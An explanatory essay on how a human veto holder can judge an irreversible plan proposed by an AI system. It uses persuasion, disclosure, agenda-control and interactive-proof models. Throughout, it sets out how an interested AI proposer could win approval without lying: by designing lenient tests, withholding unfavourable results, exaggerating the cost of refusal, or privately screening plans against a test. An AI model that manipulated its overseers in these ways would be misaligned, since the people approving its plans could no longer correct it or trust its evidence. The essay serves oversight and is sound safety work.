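# What a human veto holder should demand before approving an irreversible AI plan

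## The decision and why it is hard

A veto holder is a person or body whose approval a plan needs before anyone can carry it out. The role predates AI. A launch director can stop a rocket launch, and a drug regulator can block a new drug. AI systems now make plans and carry out long series of actions on their own, and several proposals for keeping people in control of them depend on a human who can reject a plan. That human's task is hardest when the plan is irreversible, meaning that once it starts, nobody can undo its main effects without unacceptable harm or expense.

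The proposer is whoever puts the plan forward for approval. Here that is an AI system, and in the historical cases it is an organisation. The dossier is everything the veto holder can use to decide: the plan, the summary, the evidence and any objections on file. A veto holder can make a false approval, by approving a plan that should have been rejected, or a false rejection, by rejecting one that should have been approved. One error is usually more harmful than the other. The proposer also usually knows much more about the plan than the veto holder does.

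### A judge with one bit

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described an extreme version of the decision in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He sketched a superintelligent AI that would work out what humankind would want if people knew more and thought faster, and would then act on the answer. At some point the programmers would have to start it irreversibly. He raised the possibility that a Last Judge, a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, would first look at the projected outcome and return a single bit, 1 or 0.

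The judge could not amend anything. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," Yudkowsky wrote. He reasoned that a programmer who adjusts the outcome is taking over the world, while one who stops the launch is only declining to take part. Repeated refusals bothered him too, since a team that keeps rejecting designs until it gets a result it likes is also steering. He would have allowed about three tries, which he equated to 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of three).

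His deeper worry was whether the past should have a veto at all. He imagined Americans of 1800 looking at America in 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery was gone, but most would recoil from interracial marriage and perhaps wonder whether abolition had been a mistake. He argued that something about any good future will horrify the people who came before it, precisely because things will have got better. If so, a veto holder's horror is a poor guide, because good and bad outcomes would both produce it.

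In Yudkowsky's test case, the Last Judge sees bereft parents whose infants the AI has set on some course other than growing into ordinary humans, and reads learned moral philosophy defending it. He did not expect this to happen, but he admitted that if he wrote down ten such questions, he would not get all ten right. He left open whether a Last Judge was needed and said one would be hard to set up safely.

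### An approver who has to understand

In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a short talk, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman (2023) applied the veto to everyday business decisions. He started from a future in which AI systems mostly do what their makers intend. Even then, he thought, AI-run companies would outpace human-run ones, and people would come under pressure to hand over more and more decisions. So he suggested building AI systems with a "leash" that the systems themselves enforce. Before any consequential action, such as a large transaction or firing someone, the AI must get approval from a human who understands the rationale, the costs and the benefits. Just clicking "Okay" would not count. The AI might need to teach the person the background first, and perhaps quiz them to check that they understood it.

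That asks far more of the approver than Yudkowsky asked of the judge. It also lets the proposer both teach the approver and write the test of what the approver has learned. Schulman could accept this because he assumed that the alignment problem, getting AI systems to do what people intend, was more or less under control. A veto holder cannot assume this if part of their job is to find out whether it is true.

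Schulman himself called the idea deeply flawed. He said approval slows things down, so there would be constant pressure to drop it. He thought the most serious flaw was that governments would come under pressure to stop AIs from doing work they ought to be allowed to do, much as New York's subway trains still carry conductors because the conductors' union lobbied for it.

Half of the proposal is now standard engineering advice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, gives a rule that an AI agent stops and asks a person whenever its chance of success falls below a threshold, the cost exceeds its budget, or the action is in a set of irreversible ones. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they would do if wrong. The sorting matters because people who see too many prompts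 start approving by reflex. Both schemes specify when an agent must ask, but not what the person must understand before answering. Some people doubt that a human could evaluate very large plans at all.

### What a single approval takes away

Ordinary approval works largely because it is repeated. A manager who signs off on purchases every week finds out how last month's turned out, learns which colleagues exaggerate, and can send back what does not work. A veto holder approving a single irreversible plan has no earlier rounds to learn from, and cannot undo the plan after discovering that the dossier was misleading.

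The same thing happens on a small scale inside an agent's work. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that a chatbot's misstatement can be corrected, while an agent with access to tools has already changed something in the world. An irreversible step taken early limits the corrections available at every later step, so a mistake there affects everything that follows. Agents also tend to fill gaps with assumptions and continue without reporting or logging them. Approving a long plan therefore means approving many smaller decisions that the veto holder never saw.

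Irreversibility is a matter of degree, though. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, an essay from the effective altruism community, distinguishes effects that would fade on their own from effects that people could reverse if they tried. Some parts of a plan can be permanent while others are easy to undo.

### The arithmetic of yes and no

Suppose a plan is either good or bad. Approving a good plan gains 1, approving a bad one loses 99, and refusing gives 0, in whatever unit the veto holder cares about. Before reading the dossier, the veto holder thinks the plan has a 0.9 chance of being good.

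Write p for that chance. Approving is then worth

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 99 = 100p − 99,

which is above zero only when p is above 0.99. At 0.9 it comes to −9. A plan with nine chances in ten of being good is, on these numbers, one to refuse.

The threshold is high because a false approval loses 99, while a false rejection forgoes a gain of only 1. If someone could halt a bad plan and repair the damage for a total loss of 2, the threshold would drop to two thirds, and approving a plan with a 0.9 probability of being good would have an expected value of 0.7. Yudkowsky wanted his AI to apply the same asymmetry by being conservative about saying "yes" and listening carefully for "no".

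Raising the chance that the plan is good from 0.9 to 0.99 means raising the odds from 9 to 1 to 99 to 1, so the dossier has to multiply the odds by eleven. To do that, the evidence in it must be at least eleven times as likely to turn up if the plan is good as if it is bad. Passing a test that passes every good plan and catches nine bad plans in ten multiplies the odds by ten, which falls just short. The Last Judge's horror multiplies them by close to one, because good and bad futures would both provoke it.

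### "Not yet" as a third answer

The veto holder can also test the plan before deciding. Suppose a test exposes every bad plan, and the delay it causes lowers the payoff by 0.1. Before subtracting that loss, the veto holder gets 1 if the plan passes and is approved, which happens nine times in ten, and 0 if it fails and is refused. Testing first therefore has an expected payoff of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, compared with −9 for approving now and 0 for refusing now. A perfect test would be worth running as long as the delay lowered the payoff by no more than 0.9.

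What happens at other starting beliefs is less obvious:

| Chance the plan is good | Approve now | Refuse | Test first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −94 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 0.9 | −9 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.995 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.895 |
| 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.9 |

At 0.995, the plan has cleared the 0.99 threshold and approving it has a positive expected value, but testing it first is still better. While the test is available, immediate approval is best only above roughly 0.999, and outright refusal is best only below 0.1. Between those two figures, testing first is best.

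Economists worked out the general principle half a century ago, mostly using forests as examples. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, objected to treating uncertain environmental damage as if it were known. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public woodland. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are not risk-averse, because they ignore what they could learn by waiting.

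*Quasi-option value*, a chapter of the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, shows the mechanism with the example of a forest. Its owner can clear it for farming now, commit to preserving it forever, or wait one period and find out how valuable it is as a forest. After waiting, clearing brings 140 whatever the owner learns, while preserving brings 320 if the forest proves very valuable and 60 if it proves to be worth little. Waiting lets the owner choose the better option in either case, so it has a higher expected value than either immediate commitment. The gain from being able to learn before committing is the quasi-option value.

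Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, turned this into an exact rule for choosing between now, later and never. The decision maker should act now only if the project's expected net value exceeds the value of what they would learn by waiting plus the value of keeping the option to act later even if they learn nothing. In the 0.995 row of the table, acting now is worth 0.5. Waiting and learning nothing would still be worth 0.4, since the plan would go ahead after a delay that lowers its value by 0.1. The test adds 0.495, the expected loss it prevents. The total is 0.895, which exceeds 0.5, so the veto holder should wait. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, had reached much the same rule for business investment, that a firm should commit only when deferring costs more than the information is expected to be worth.

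According to the OECD chapter, delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. A veto holder who says "not yet" therefore needs to be able to name the test that will take place in the meantime. Otherwise, they will face the same decision later with the same evidence and less time.

The practical value of waiting is less settled than the theory. The OECD chapter found few estimates, and their results differ. Bulte and colleagues (2002) found that, for tropical forest in Costa Rica, quasi-option value mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuation of the forest right. Corrigan and colleagues (2008) surveyed 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, and put the cost of committing now, instead of learning for another year, at more than three quarters of what respondents would pay in total. Waiting is worth so much in the example above because the loss is so large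 and the test so good. It would be worth less to a veto holder facing a milder loss or a weaker test.

### When refusal does harm

Scoring refusal as zero is a generous assumption. Yudkowsky explicitly assumed that one can say "No" at any point before the launch and humanity will be no worse off than before. *SIAI CV critique*, an early response to his proposal, asked how one project's decision to hold back would prevent others from building superintelligent minds by other means. Climate policy has the same structure, as the OECD chapter observes. Postponing controls avoids spending that nobody can recover if the danger turns out to be small, but the planet keeps warming in the meantime, and some of that warming is also irreversible.

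Suppose refusal is worth −10, because a rival would then go ahead with something worse. Approving the untested plan, at −9, is now better than refusing it. Testing first is worth −0.2, given a 90% chance of gaining 1, a 10% chance of having to refuse and losing 10, and a loss of 0.1 from the delay. So even in an emergency serious enough to make approval better than refusal, a short test can still be much better than approving without one. With the other figures unchanged, approving without a test would be the better choice only if the loss from the delay were more than 8.9.

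This kind of pressure can also lead people to remove the veto. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, a later critique on the forum LessWrong, considers a version in which an idealised extrapolation of a person holds the off switch, and describes how sensible people might disable it. The judge keeps refusing, and the team concludes, reasonably but wrongly, that the switch is faulty. Because a rival with a worse design is close to launching, they go ahead without the judge. In other scenarios, the switch may fail to trigger, or reckless people may remove it because they are sure their design is right. The essay compares the judge to a seatbelt, which becomes dangerous to a driver who believes it protects against everything.

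A veto holder should therefore take the losses from delay seriously and ask for an estimate of them. But the proposer is often best placed to supply that estimate, and gains if the veto holder believes there is no time for a test.

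## Models of an interested proposer: who should choose the evidence

A proposer that wants approval can often get it without lying. It may be able to choose which tests to run, which true facts to report, or which plan comes up for a decision. Economists and political scientists have modelled each of these powers, mostly with prosecutors, salesmen and public officials in mind. An AI proposer fits some of the models' assumptions better than others.

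### A proposer that designs the test

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, asked whether anyone can persuade a rational listener who knows exactly what the persuader is doing. In their example, a prosecutor and a judge both start out believing that a defendant has a 0.3 chance of being guilty. The judge considers wrongful conviction and wrongful acquittal equally bad, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses the investigation, including whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, but he must by law report its full outcome.

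With no investigation, the judge always acquits. A fully accurate investigation would lead her to convict the 30% of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor gets more convictions from a less accurate investigation. Out of 100 defendants, it returns a "guilty" result for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Given that result, the judge puts the chance of guilt at exactly one half and convicts. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that 70% are innocent and knows why the prosecutor chose this investigation.

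The investigation does not help her. She would have been right 70 times in 100 if she had acquitted everyone. With the investigation, she is right about the 30 guilty defendants and the 40 innocent ones she acquits, which is also 70.

The same method works on the veto holder who gains 1 from approving a good plan, loses 99 from approving a bad one, and starts with a 0.9 chance that the plan is good. Suppose the proposer designs a test that every good plan passes and that a bad plan passes with probability x. After a pass, the chance that the plan is good is

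0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1x).

Approval requires this to be at least 0.99. The proposer therefore makes x as large as that allows, which is 1/11. The veto holder approves every plan that passes, and the expected gain is

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × (1/11) × 99 = 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.

If the veto holder instead chose the perfect test from the earlier example, the expected gain would be 0.9, ignoring any delay. The proposer's test reduces that gain to zero, even though it catches ten bad plans in eleven and never fails a good one. It raises the proposer's chance of approval only from 90% to 90.9%.

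Bayes' rule, the formula for updating beliefs on evidence, allows this because it only requires the possible later beliefs to average out to the starting one. Here the veto holder's belief ends up at 0 one time in eleven and at 0.99 the other ten times, and (1/11) × 0 + (10/11) × 0.99 = 0.9. The best design for the proposer makes the bad news conclusive, since the veto holder would have refused without any news, and makes the good news just good enough to win approval. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that this pattern holds generally. The test's errors are also hard to detect, because they are all among the approvals, and an audit of the refused plans would find every refusal correct.

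A veto holder who cannot choose the test can still set a higher bar in advance. Suppose they will approve only if a pass is 110 times as likely for a good plan as for a bad one. The proposer then has to offer a test that lets through only one bad plan in 110, and the expected gain rises to 0.81. But the rule is hard to keep. If the proposer instead offers a test that lets through one bad plan in 20, and the plan passes, the chance that it is good is 0.994, so approving looks better than refusing. A proposer that expects the veto holder to give in will offer the weaker test.

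### Knowing how the test works

Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge knows how the investigation works and hears its true result. They defend this assumption by pointing out that American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and that researchers who want to publish a clinical trial in a major medical journal must register it before enrolling anyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow also proved that no other form of communication would give the persuader more. So this proposer can win approval from a rational veto holder at most ten times in eleven.

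Frechette (2017) presented an experiment that weakens the assumption that the sender is bound by its announced rule. The sender announces a rule for what message to send, then learns the truth and may secretly revise the rule. The message follows the announced rule with some fixed probability, and otherwise follows the revised one. Suppose a proposer announces a perfect test to the veto holder, but will report a pass, even for a bad plan, whenever it gets the chance to revise the test. A pass then justifies approval only if the chance of a secret revision is at most one in eleven. Even with a perfect test, a veto holder who is only 90% sure that the announced test is the one that ran should therefore refuse.

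*The Compliance Gap* (2026) applies the persuasion model to AI systems trained on people's ratings of their answers. It argues that this training rewards text that leaves users believing the AI has followed their instructions, which makes the text a persuasion signal. That seems right about the incentive, but the judge in the persuasion model knows how often an innocent defendant gets a "guilty" result, whereas a veto holder doesn't know how often a confident summary accompanies a bad plan unless somebody has measured it. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) drops the requirement that the persuader commit to a signalling scheme in advance and has it describe the scheme in the conversation instead, but a veto holder would have to check that description too.

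*Information Design With Large Language Models* (2025) adds framing to the model, meaning language that may shift beliefs in ways Bayes' rule would not justify. The proposer can frame the description of the test or of whoever ran it. Experiments have measured how much such framing influences people. In the model, a rational veto holder does no worse than if they had heard nothing, but a misled one can do much worse. For example, if the veto holder thinks the test lets through one in eleven bad plans when it really lets through one in two, approving every plan that passes has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.05 × 99 = −4.05.

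### Treating silence as bad news

Sometimes the proposer already has the facts, and the veto holder can check any that it reports. The proposer then gains nothing by lying but may gain by leaving facts out. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, argued that a sceptical buyer can defeat this tactic. He imagined a monopolist selling closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples. If the label reads "at least six apples", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty. A seller who expects buyers to reason like this does best by stating the exact number.

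Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. The buyer assumes that anything missing is very unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything. This looks like an easy defence for a veto holder, who could refuse whenever something was missing and would need no rival expert.

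Irreversibility weakens Grossman's argument. His buyers check the facts after the sale, and can return a diamond that weighs less than the seller guaranteed. A veto holder cannot return an irreversible plan, so only facts that somebody can check before approval count. Some statements can never be checked. Grossman's example is a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world, which he contrasts with the number of oranges in a box.

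The veto holder also has to know what is missing. Milgrom acknowledged that his buyer can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Buyers of apples know that a box contains some number of apples, so they can tell when the seller hasn't reported it. A veto holder may not know that a particular failure mode exists, let alone that the proposer has studied it. *Strategic Argumentation*, a paper about advisers who may be honest or may have an agenda, gives the example of a patient who does not know which factors to consider when choosing a treatment. That patient would not notice if the doctor left one out.

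Even a reader who knows which fact to ask for may not know whether the proposer has it. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explains that sellers with bad enough news can then stay silent and be mistaken for sellers with no news. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) finds the same partial disclosure among company managers. Suppose a veto holder starts with a 0.995 chance that a plan is good, and there is an even chance that the proposer has run a conclusive safety analysis. The proposer reports a good result and hides a bad one. Out of 2,000 such plans, 1,990 are good and 10 are bad. The proposer stays silent about the 995 good plans it has not analysed and all 10 bad ones. After silence, the chance that the plan is good is 995/1,005, or just over 0.99, so the veto holder approves all of these plans, including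 the 10 bad ones. If the veto holder knew that the analysis had taken place, silence would prove the plan bad. It is therefore worth demanding a record of which analyses the proposer ran, from a source other than the proposer, even before asking for the results.

### Ten facts out of a hundred

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the available facts. In the equilibrium he describes, the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one reported. A veto holder who reads a summary of a long dossier is in much the same position.

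Suppose the proposer has run 100 independent trials of parts of the plan. A good plan passes each trial with probability 0.95 and a bad plan with probability 0.6. The veto holder has time to read ten results. Even a bad plan passes about 60 trials, so if the proposer selects the ten results, they will all be passes for either kind of plan and almost worthless as evidence.

If the veto holder draws the ten at random, ten passes are (0.95/0.6)¹⁰ ≈ 99 times as likely from a good plan as from a bad one, far more than the factor of eleven that approval requires. A single failure among the ten would reduce the factor to about 8, and the veto holder should then refuse or look at more trials. The two cases differ only in how the ten are selected; the reading takes the same time, and the pages might even be identical.

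Real readers are also less sceptical than these models require. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran the disclosure game in a laboratory. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Someone approving a single irreversible plan doesn't get that feedback.

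*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines whether competition between advisers solves the problem. A strategically sophisticated decision maker who knows the relevant variables and what the advisers want may not need competition. One who lacks this knowledge cannot generally rely on competition alone, but it helps more if the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed. This is a reason to assign a red-team briefing (a case against the plan) to people or systems that gain from finding faults, rather than just to a second adviser.

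### Take it or leave it

So far the plan has been fixed. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies a proposer who chooses what to put up for approval. In a local referendum on public spending, an official proposes a budget, and if voters reject it, they get whatever budget the law provides. The official wants the largest budget that will pass. This need not be cynical, since a school superintendent may sincerely believe that the community needs more schooling.

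A hypothetical town council can approve or refuse an AI system's plan to enlarge a reservoir, which would irreversibly flood a valley. The council wants the reservoir to cover 40 square kilometres and dislikes each square kilometre above or below that equally. The AI system aims to make the reservoir as large as possible. The existing reservoir covers 20, so refusal leaves the council 20 short of its ideal. A proposal for 60 would overshoot by the same amount, so the council is indifferent between the two and, as in Romer and Rosenthal's model, accepts. The proposer gets the largest reservoir the council would accept, and the council is no better off than if it had refused.

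| Reservoir if the council refuses (km²) | Distance from the council's ideal | Largest proposal it will accept (km²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 80 |
| 20 | 20 | 60 |
| 30 | 10 | 50 |
| 40 | 0 | 40 |

A proposer can extract more when the fallback is worse. Romer and Rosenthal use the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the larger the replacement voters will approve, although under standard cost-benefit analysis the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the old one's quality. If the old bridge is bad enough, voters will approve a new one that is larger than any of them wants.

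Demanding alternatives can give the council a better fallback than refusal. Suppose its engineers prepare a sound plan for 30 square kilometres. The AI can no longer get more than 50 approved, because the council would choose 30 over anything above 50. The alternative improves the outcome even if nobody builds it. It needn't be as clever as the AI's plan, but the council must be able to see that it would work. If doubts about the engineers' plan make the council rate it only slightly above refusal, it will limit the AI only slightly.

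It also matters who proposes the alternative. Ambrus, Baranovskyi and Kolb, in *A delegation-based theory of expertise*, found that a second expert can help a decision maker even if both experts have the same bias, although they may exaggerate their biases. The experts in their model have imperfect information, whereas nothing is uncertain in the reservoir example. There, two AI systems that care only about size have no reason to offer a smaller reservoir than each other, and both can propose 60 square kilometres. A second system helps if it gains from having its own plan chosen, or if the council asks it for something different, such as the best plan under 40 square kilometres.

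Romer and Rosenthal assume that the law sets the fallback and that everyone knows what it is, but an AI proposer may be the council's main source on what happens after a refusal. If it convinces the council that the old dam is about to fail, the council will accept a reservoir of 80. If the dam is in fact sound, the council ends up 40 away from its ideal, whereas refusing would have left it only 20 away. The dossier should therefore include an independent estimate of what would follow a refusal, alongside the alternatives. All this adds work. Romer and Rosenthal note that having a single proposer keeps the effort of deciding low, and developing a credible alternative to a complicated plan could take months.

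### Unknown aims and superior knowledge

Each of these models gives the proposer a known aim, but an AI system's aim may be unknown, which weakens some defences more than others. A veto holder who knows a test's error rates can ignore motives, because a pass is equally strong evidence whatever the proposer wanted. Treating silence as bad news does depend on motives, because an AI that wanted a good plan refused could get that result by withholding favourable evidence. An AI whose aims are close to the veto holder's is not necessarily more forthcoming. Kamenica and Gentzkow found that bringing the two sides' preferences closer together can reduce how much information passes between them.

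The AI's superior knowledge is harder to deal with. The perfect test worth 0.9 may not exist, or only the AI may be able to devise it. The AI could then suggest tests, as long as someone else measures their error rates by running them on plans already known to be bad. If a test catches 32 out of 32 such plans, the veto holder can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in eleven. This applies only to bad plans like the ones in the trial, and a capable AI's bad plans may be subtler.

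A proposer that can try plans on the test before submitting one can choose which evidence the veto holder sees. Suppose a test passes one bad plan in 100, with each result independent of the others. An AI that can privately test 100 bad plans has a 63% chance of finding at least one that passes. If it submits only that plan, the veto holder sees only the pass. The veto holder should therefore withhold the details of the test until the plan is final, and count every version of the plan that anyone has run through the test.

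## What a person with limited time can verify

Setting tests, asking for missing facts and demanding alternatives are useful only if somebody can check the results. Some AI safety researchers think nobody can do this for the most powerful plans. In one of their examples, the plan is an enormous string of machine instructions. When decoded, the instructions seem to describe DNA that codes for a protein factory, which would then build a factory for molecular machines. A reviewer might confirm some of that, but would struggle to confirm that the plan does only this.

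Real plans also branch. An AI system's plan may be to build a laboratory, run experiments, and decide what to make once the results are in. Nobody can review the later steps, because they don't exist yet. Approving the plan means trusting the judgement of the system that will fill them in, which is what the veto holder wanted to avoid.

A related argument is that people want an AI's plan because the AI knows things they don't. If people could work out all of a plan's effects in advance, the AI would have to be weaker than they are in that field. So a plan powerful enough to need an AI would be too hard for people to check. Someone in the thirteenth century with a correct drawing of an air conditioner could not have predicted that cold air would come out, because the machine depends on physics that nobody knew then.

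Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a while by hand, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 works without trusting whoever found it. Many claims in a plan can be checked the same way, such as that a timetable has no clashes or that a budget stays under its limit. This doesn't work for the DNA string, because the claim is that it will have no other effects, and no list of tests can cover every possible effect.

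The veto holder can partly address branching by approving the laboratory and the experiments, but requiring a new approval for whatever the AI wants to make afterwards. This works if the early steps are reversible, though each new approval takes time. It doesn't help if nobody can evaluate the irreversible step itself. The veto holder then still has only the 0.9 they started with, and should refuse. The objection is right about such plans and is a reason to refuse them, but it isn't a reason to stop checking other plans.

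### Questioning someone who knows more

Computer scientists have a theory of how a weak checker can test a powerful adviser it does not trust. In an interactive proof, a prover of unlimited ability makes a claim, and a verifier with limited time asks it questions, usually chosen at random. The verifier must have a high probability of accepting a true claim from an honest prover and at most a small probability of accepting a false claim from any prover.

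In a standard illustration, a colour-blind woman holds two balls that look identical to her. A friend says that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped. He can always tell if the colours differ, but otherwise he has to guess, and his chance of being right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. Ten correct answers are therefore strong evidence of a difference she can't see. Being persuasive wouldn't help him pass the test, because he can't influence the coin.

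The verifier in this theory never makes a mistake, unlike a person. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, adapted the idea to a person questioning a large language model. In their main example, an AI proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. Before any discussion, the organiser writes out every requirement. Each session must fit the availability of its speakers and room, and sessions that share a speaker or a room must not overlap. The schedule then stays fixed during the review, which starts again if the AI revises it.

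In each round, the organiser picks one requirement at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. This is a local check, a test of one small part of a plan that a person can do without trusting the proposer. The availability records are source records, meaning records made without the proposer's wording. If a speaker called Lee has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel starting at 10:15, the check fails whatever the AI says.

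The organiser rejects the plan if any check fails. Each passed check adds evidence, and she accepts only when the evidence reaches a threshold she set beforehand. If she runs out of time first, she rejects the plan. She can ask for explanations, but they don't count towards the threshold. A proposer can't get approval from a veto holder who follows these rules by arguing until the veto holder is tired.

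### The two error bounds

Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and let c be the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly. In the worst case, every botched check ends in a pass. A false claim then passes each round with a probability of at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The evidence starts at 1, and each pass multiplies it by 1/q̄. The organiser accepts the claim when the evidence reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk of false approval she will tolerate. Zhang and colleagues proved that the probability of ever accepting a false claim is then at most δ, even if the AI adapts its answers as it goes. This is because the evidence for a false claim never goes below zero and cannot rise on average. If δ is 1/20, for example, such evidence has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever rising from 1 to the threshold of 20.

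The other result gives a minimum chance of accepting a true claim. If an honest AI answers adequately with a probability of at least a in each round, and the review takes K rounds, that chance is at least (a × c)ᴷ. With a = 1 and c = 0.99, the minimum is 0.90 after ten rounds and 0.61 after fifty. Lengthening a review to reduce the risk of false approval therefore increases the risk of false rejection.

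Both results depend on numbers that somebody else has to supply. The value of q can come from the task, since a random draw from a complete list of J requirements has at least one chance in J of finding a fault. The value of c is harder to justify because it has to hold even when the AI presents accurate answers in a way that makes mistakes likely, and nobody has yet tested the protocol on people.

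Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which one language model questioned another without prescribed checks or a threshold. The models answered questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, which is harder. The last column below divides the acceptance rate for right answers by the rate for wrong ones. The veto holder needs this ratio to be eleven to get from 0.9 to 0.99.

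| Adviser / questioner | Question set | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 7 of 47 | 101 of 151 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 / GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 2 of 45 | 83 of 153 | 12 |
| Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 134 of 417 | 24 of 96 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.5 / Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 110 of 298 | 158 of 215 | 2.0 |

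Only one pair reaches eleven, and that figure rests on two accepted wrong answers. Another pair on GPQA Diamond produced only eight wrong answers, too few to estimate anything. On the harder questions, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, so its approval was not evidence that an answer was right. Haiku did better on GPQA Diamond when the adviser was told to defend a wrong answer. It accepted 12 of 198 such answers, or 18 of 198 when the adviser also knew that its questioner was a smaller model. But a veto holder could not have told from one of these exchanges alone whether the acceptance multiplied the odds that the answer was right by 12 or by 0.8.

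### How many checks are enough

Suppose the plan in the running example is good if it meets all 20 safety requirements and bad otherwise. The veto holder checks requirements at random and may check the same one twice. If a bad plan breaks just one requirement, it passes each check with probability 0.95, so passing n checks multiplies the odds that the plan is good by 1/0.95ⁿ. This factor first exceeds 11 at n = 47.

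Checking all 20 would take less than half as long and would settle the question. Avoiding repeats helps, but the veto holder would still need to check 19 of the 20. Sampling pays off only when a bad plan has many faults:

| Requirements broken, out of 20 | Checks needed, repeats allowed | Checks needed, no repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 19 |
| 2 | 23 | 14 |
| 5 | 9 | 7 |
| 10 | 4 | 4 |

The veto holder doesn't know which row applies, but it is prudent to assume the first, because a capable proposer will have removed the faults that are easy to find. Sampling is even worse for longer lists. Zhang and colleagues calculate that an organiser who carries out each check correctly nine times in ten needs 332 passed checks to keep the risk of falsely approving a schedule with 100 requirements to at most 5%. If she draws only a fifth of her questions at random and lets the conversation suggest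 the rest, she needs 1,663. Checking all 100 requirements once would again be quicker.

Reviewers can make mistakes even in a full check. Suppose a reviewer misses one fault in ten but never reports a fault that isn't there. If this reviewer checks all 20 requirements, finding nothing is ten times as likely for a good plan as for a plan with one fault. A second reviewer who makes independent mistakes would raise that factor to 100 if both found nothing. These figures also assume that the list of requirements is complete. If no requirement covers the reservoir's effect on the town's wells, checking the list won't reveal that the reservoir would dry them out.

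### When small checks beat a full review

Random checks do much better when a single fault shows up in many of them. With the 20 requirements, one fault was visible in only one check out of 20. In 1977, the mathematician Rusins Freivalds described a more effective random check for the product of two matrices (tables of numbers). The verifier adds up a random set of columns from the claimed product, then uses the two original matrices to work out what the total should be. This is far less work than multiplying the matrices. If even one entry in the claimed product is wrong, at least half of all possible sets of columns will expose it, so five checks, each with a new random set, have at most a 1 in 32 chance of missing the error.

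Zhang and colleagues compared random checks of the product of two 20-by-20 matrices with multiplying the matrices in full, giving the reviewer the same total effort for both. They wanted at most a 5% risk of accepting a wrong product and at most a 10% risk of rejecting a correct one. Under their assumptions, the reviewer completes the full multiplication correctly with a probability of only 0.938, so this method can let a wrong product through 6.2% of the time. Five random checks reduce that risk to 3.3% and still accept a correct product at least 91.1% of the time. Four checks are too few to meet the 5% limit, and with six or more the calculation no longer guarantees the 10% limit.

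The five small checks meet both targets and the full review misses one, but this advantage depends on figures for human reliability that Zhang and colleagues chose as illustrations. When they halved the assumed difficulty of the full multiplication, the full review's risk of accepting a wrong product fell to 3.4%, and it met both targets too. Splitting a review is worthwhile if each part is much easier than the whole and likely to expose any fault.

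Arguments in words are harder to split like this, because a step can look fine alone and still not support the next one. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

### Proofs that a computer checks

A formal proof is the format least open to rhetoric. In a language such as Lean, every step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a program checks them all. A proof's confident tone or elegance doesn't affect the result, and the program's accuracy doesn't decline over a long proof.

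Proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose don't have this protection. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI reviewing tool, examined eleven papers OpenAI had released on central mathematical problems and found a nontrivial mistake in each that OpenAI's own models had missed. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that experts confirmed the mistakes, though the papers' main conclusions survived revision. In another case from the *Notes*, GPT-6 Pro repaired a faulty proof, and three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found an error that broke the proof. The three clean reviews came from related systems, so they were much weaker evidence than three independent reviews would have been.

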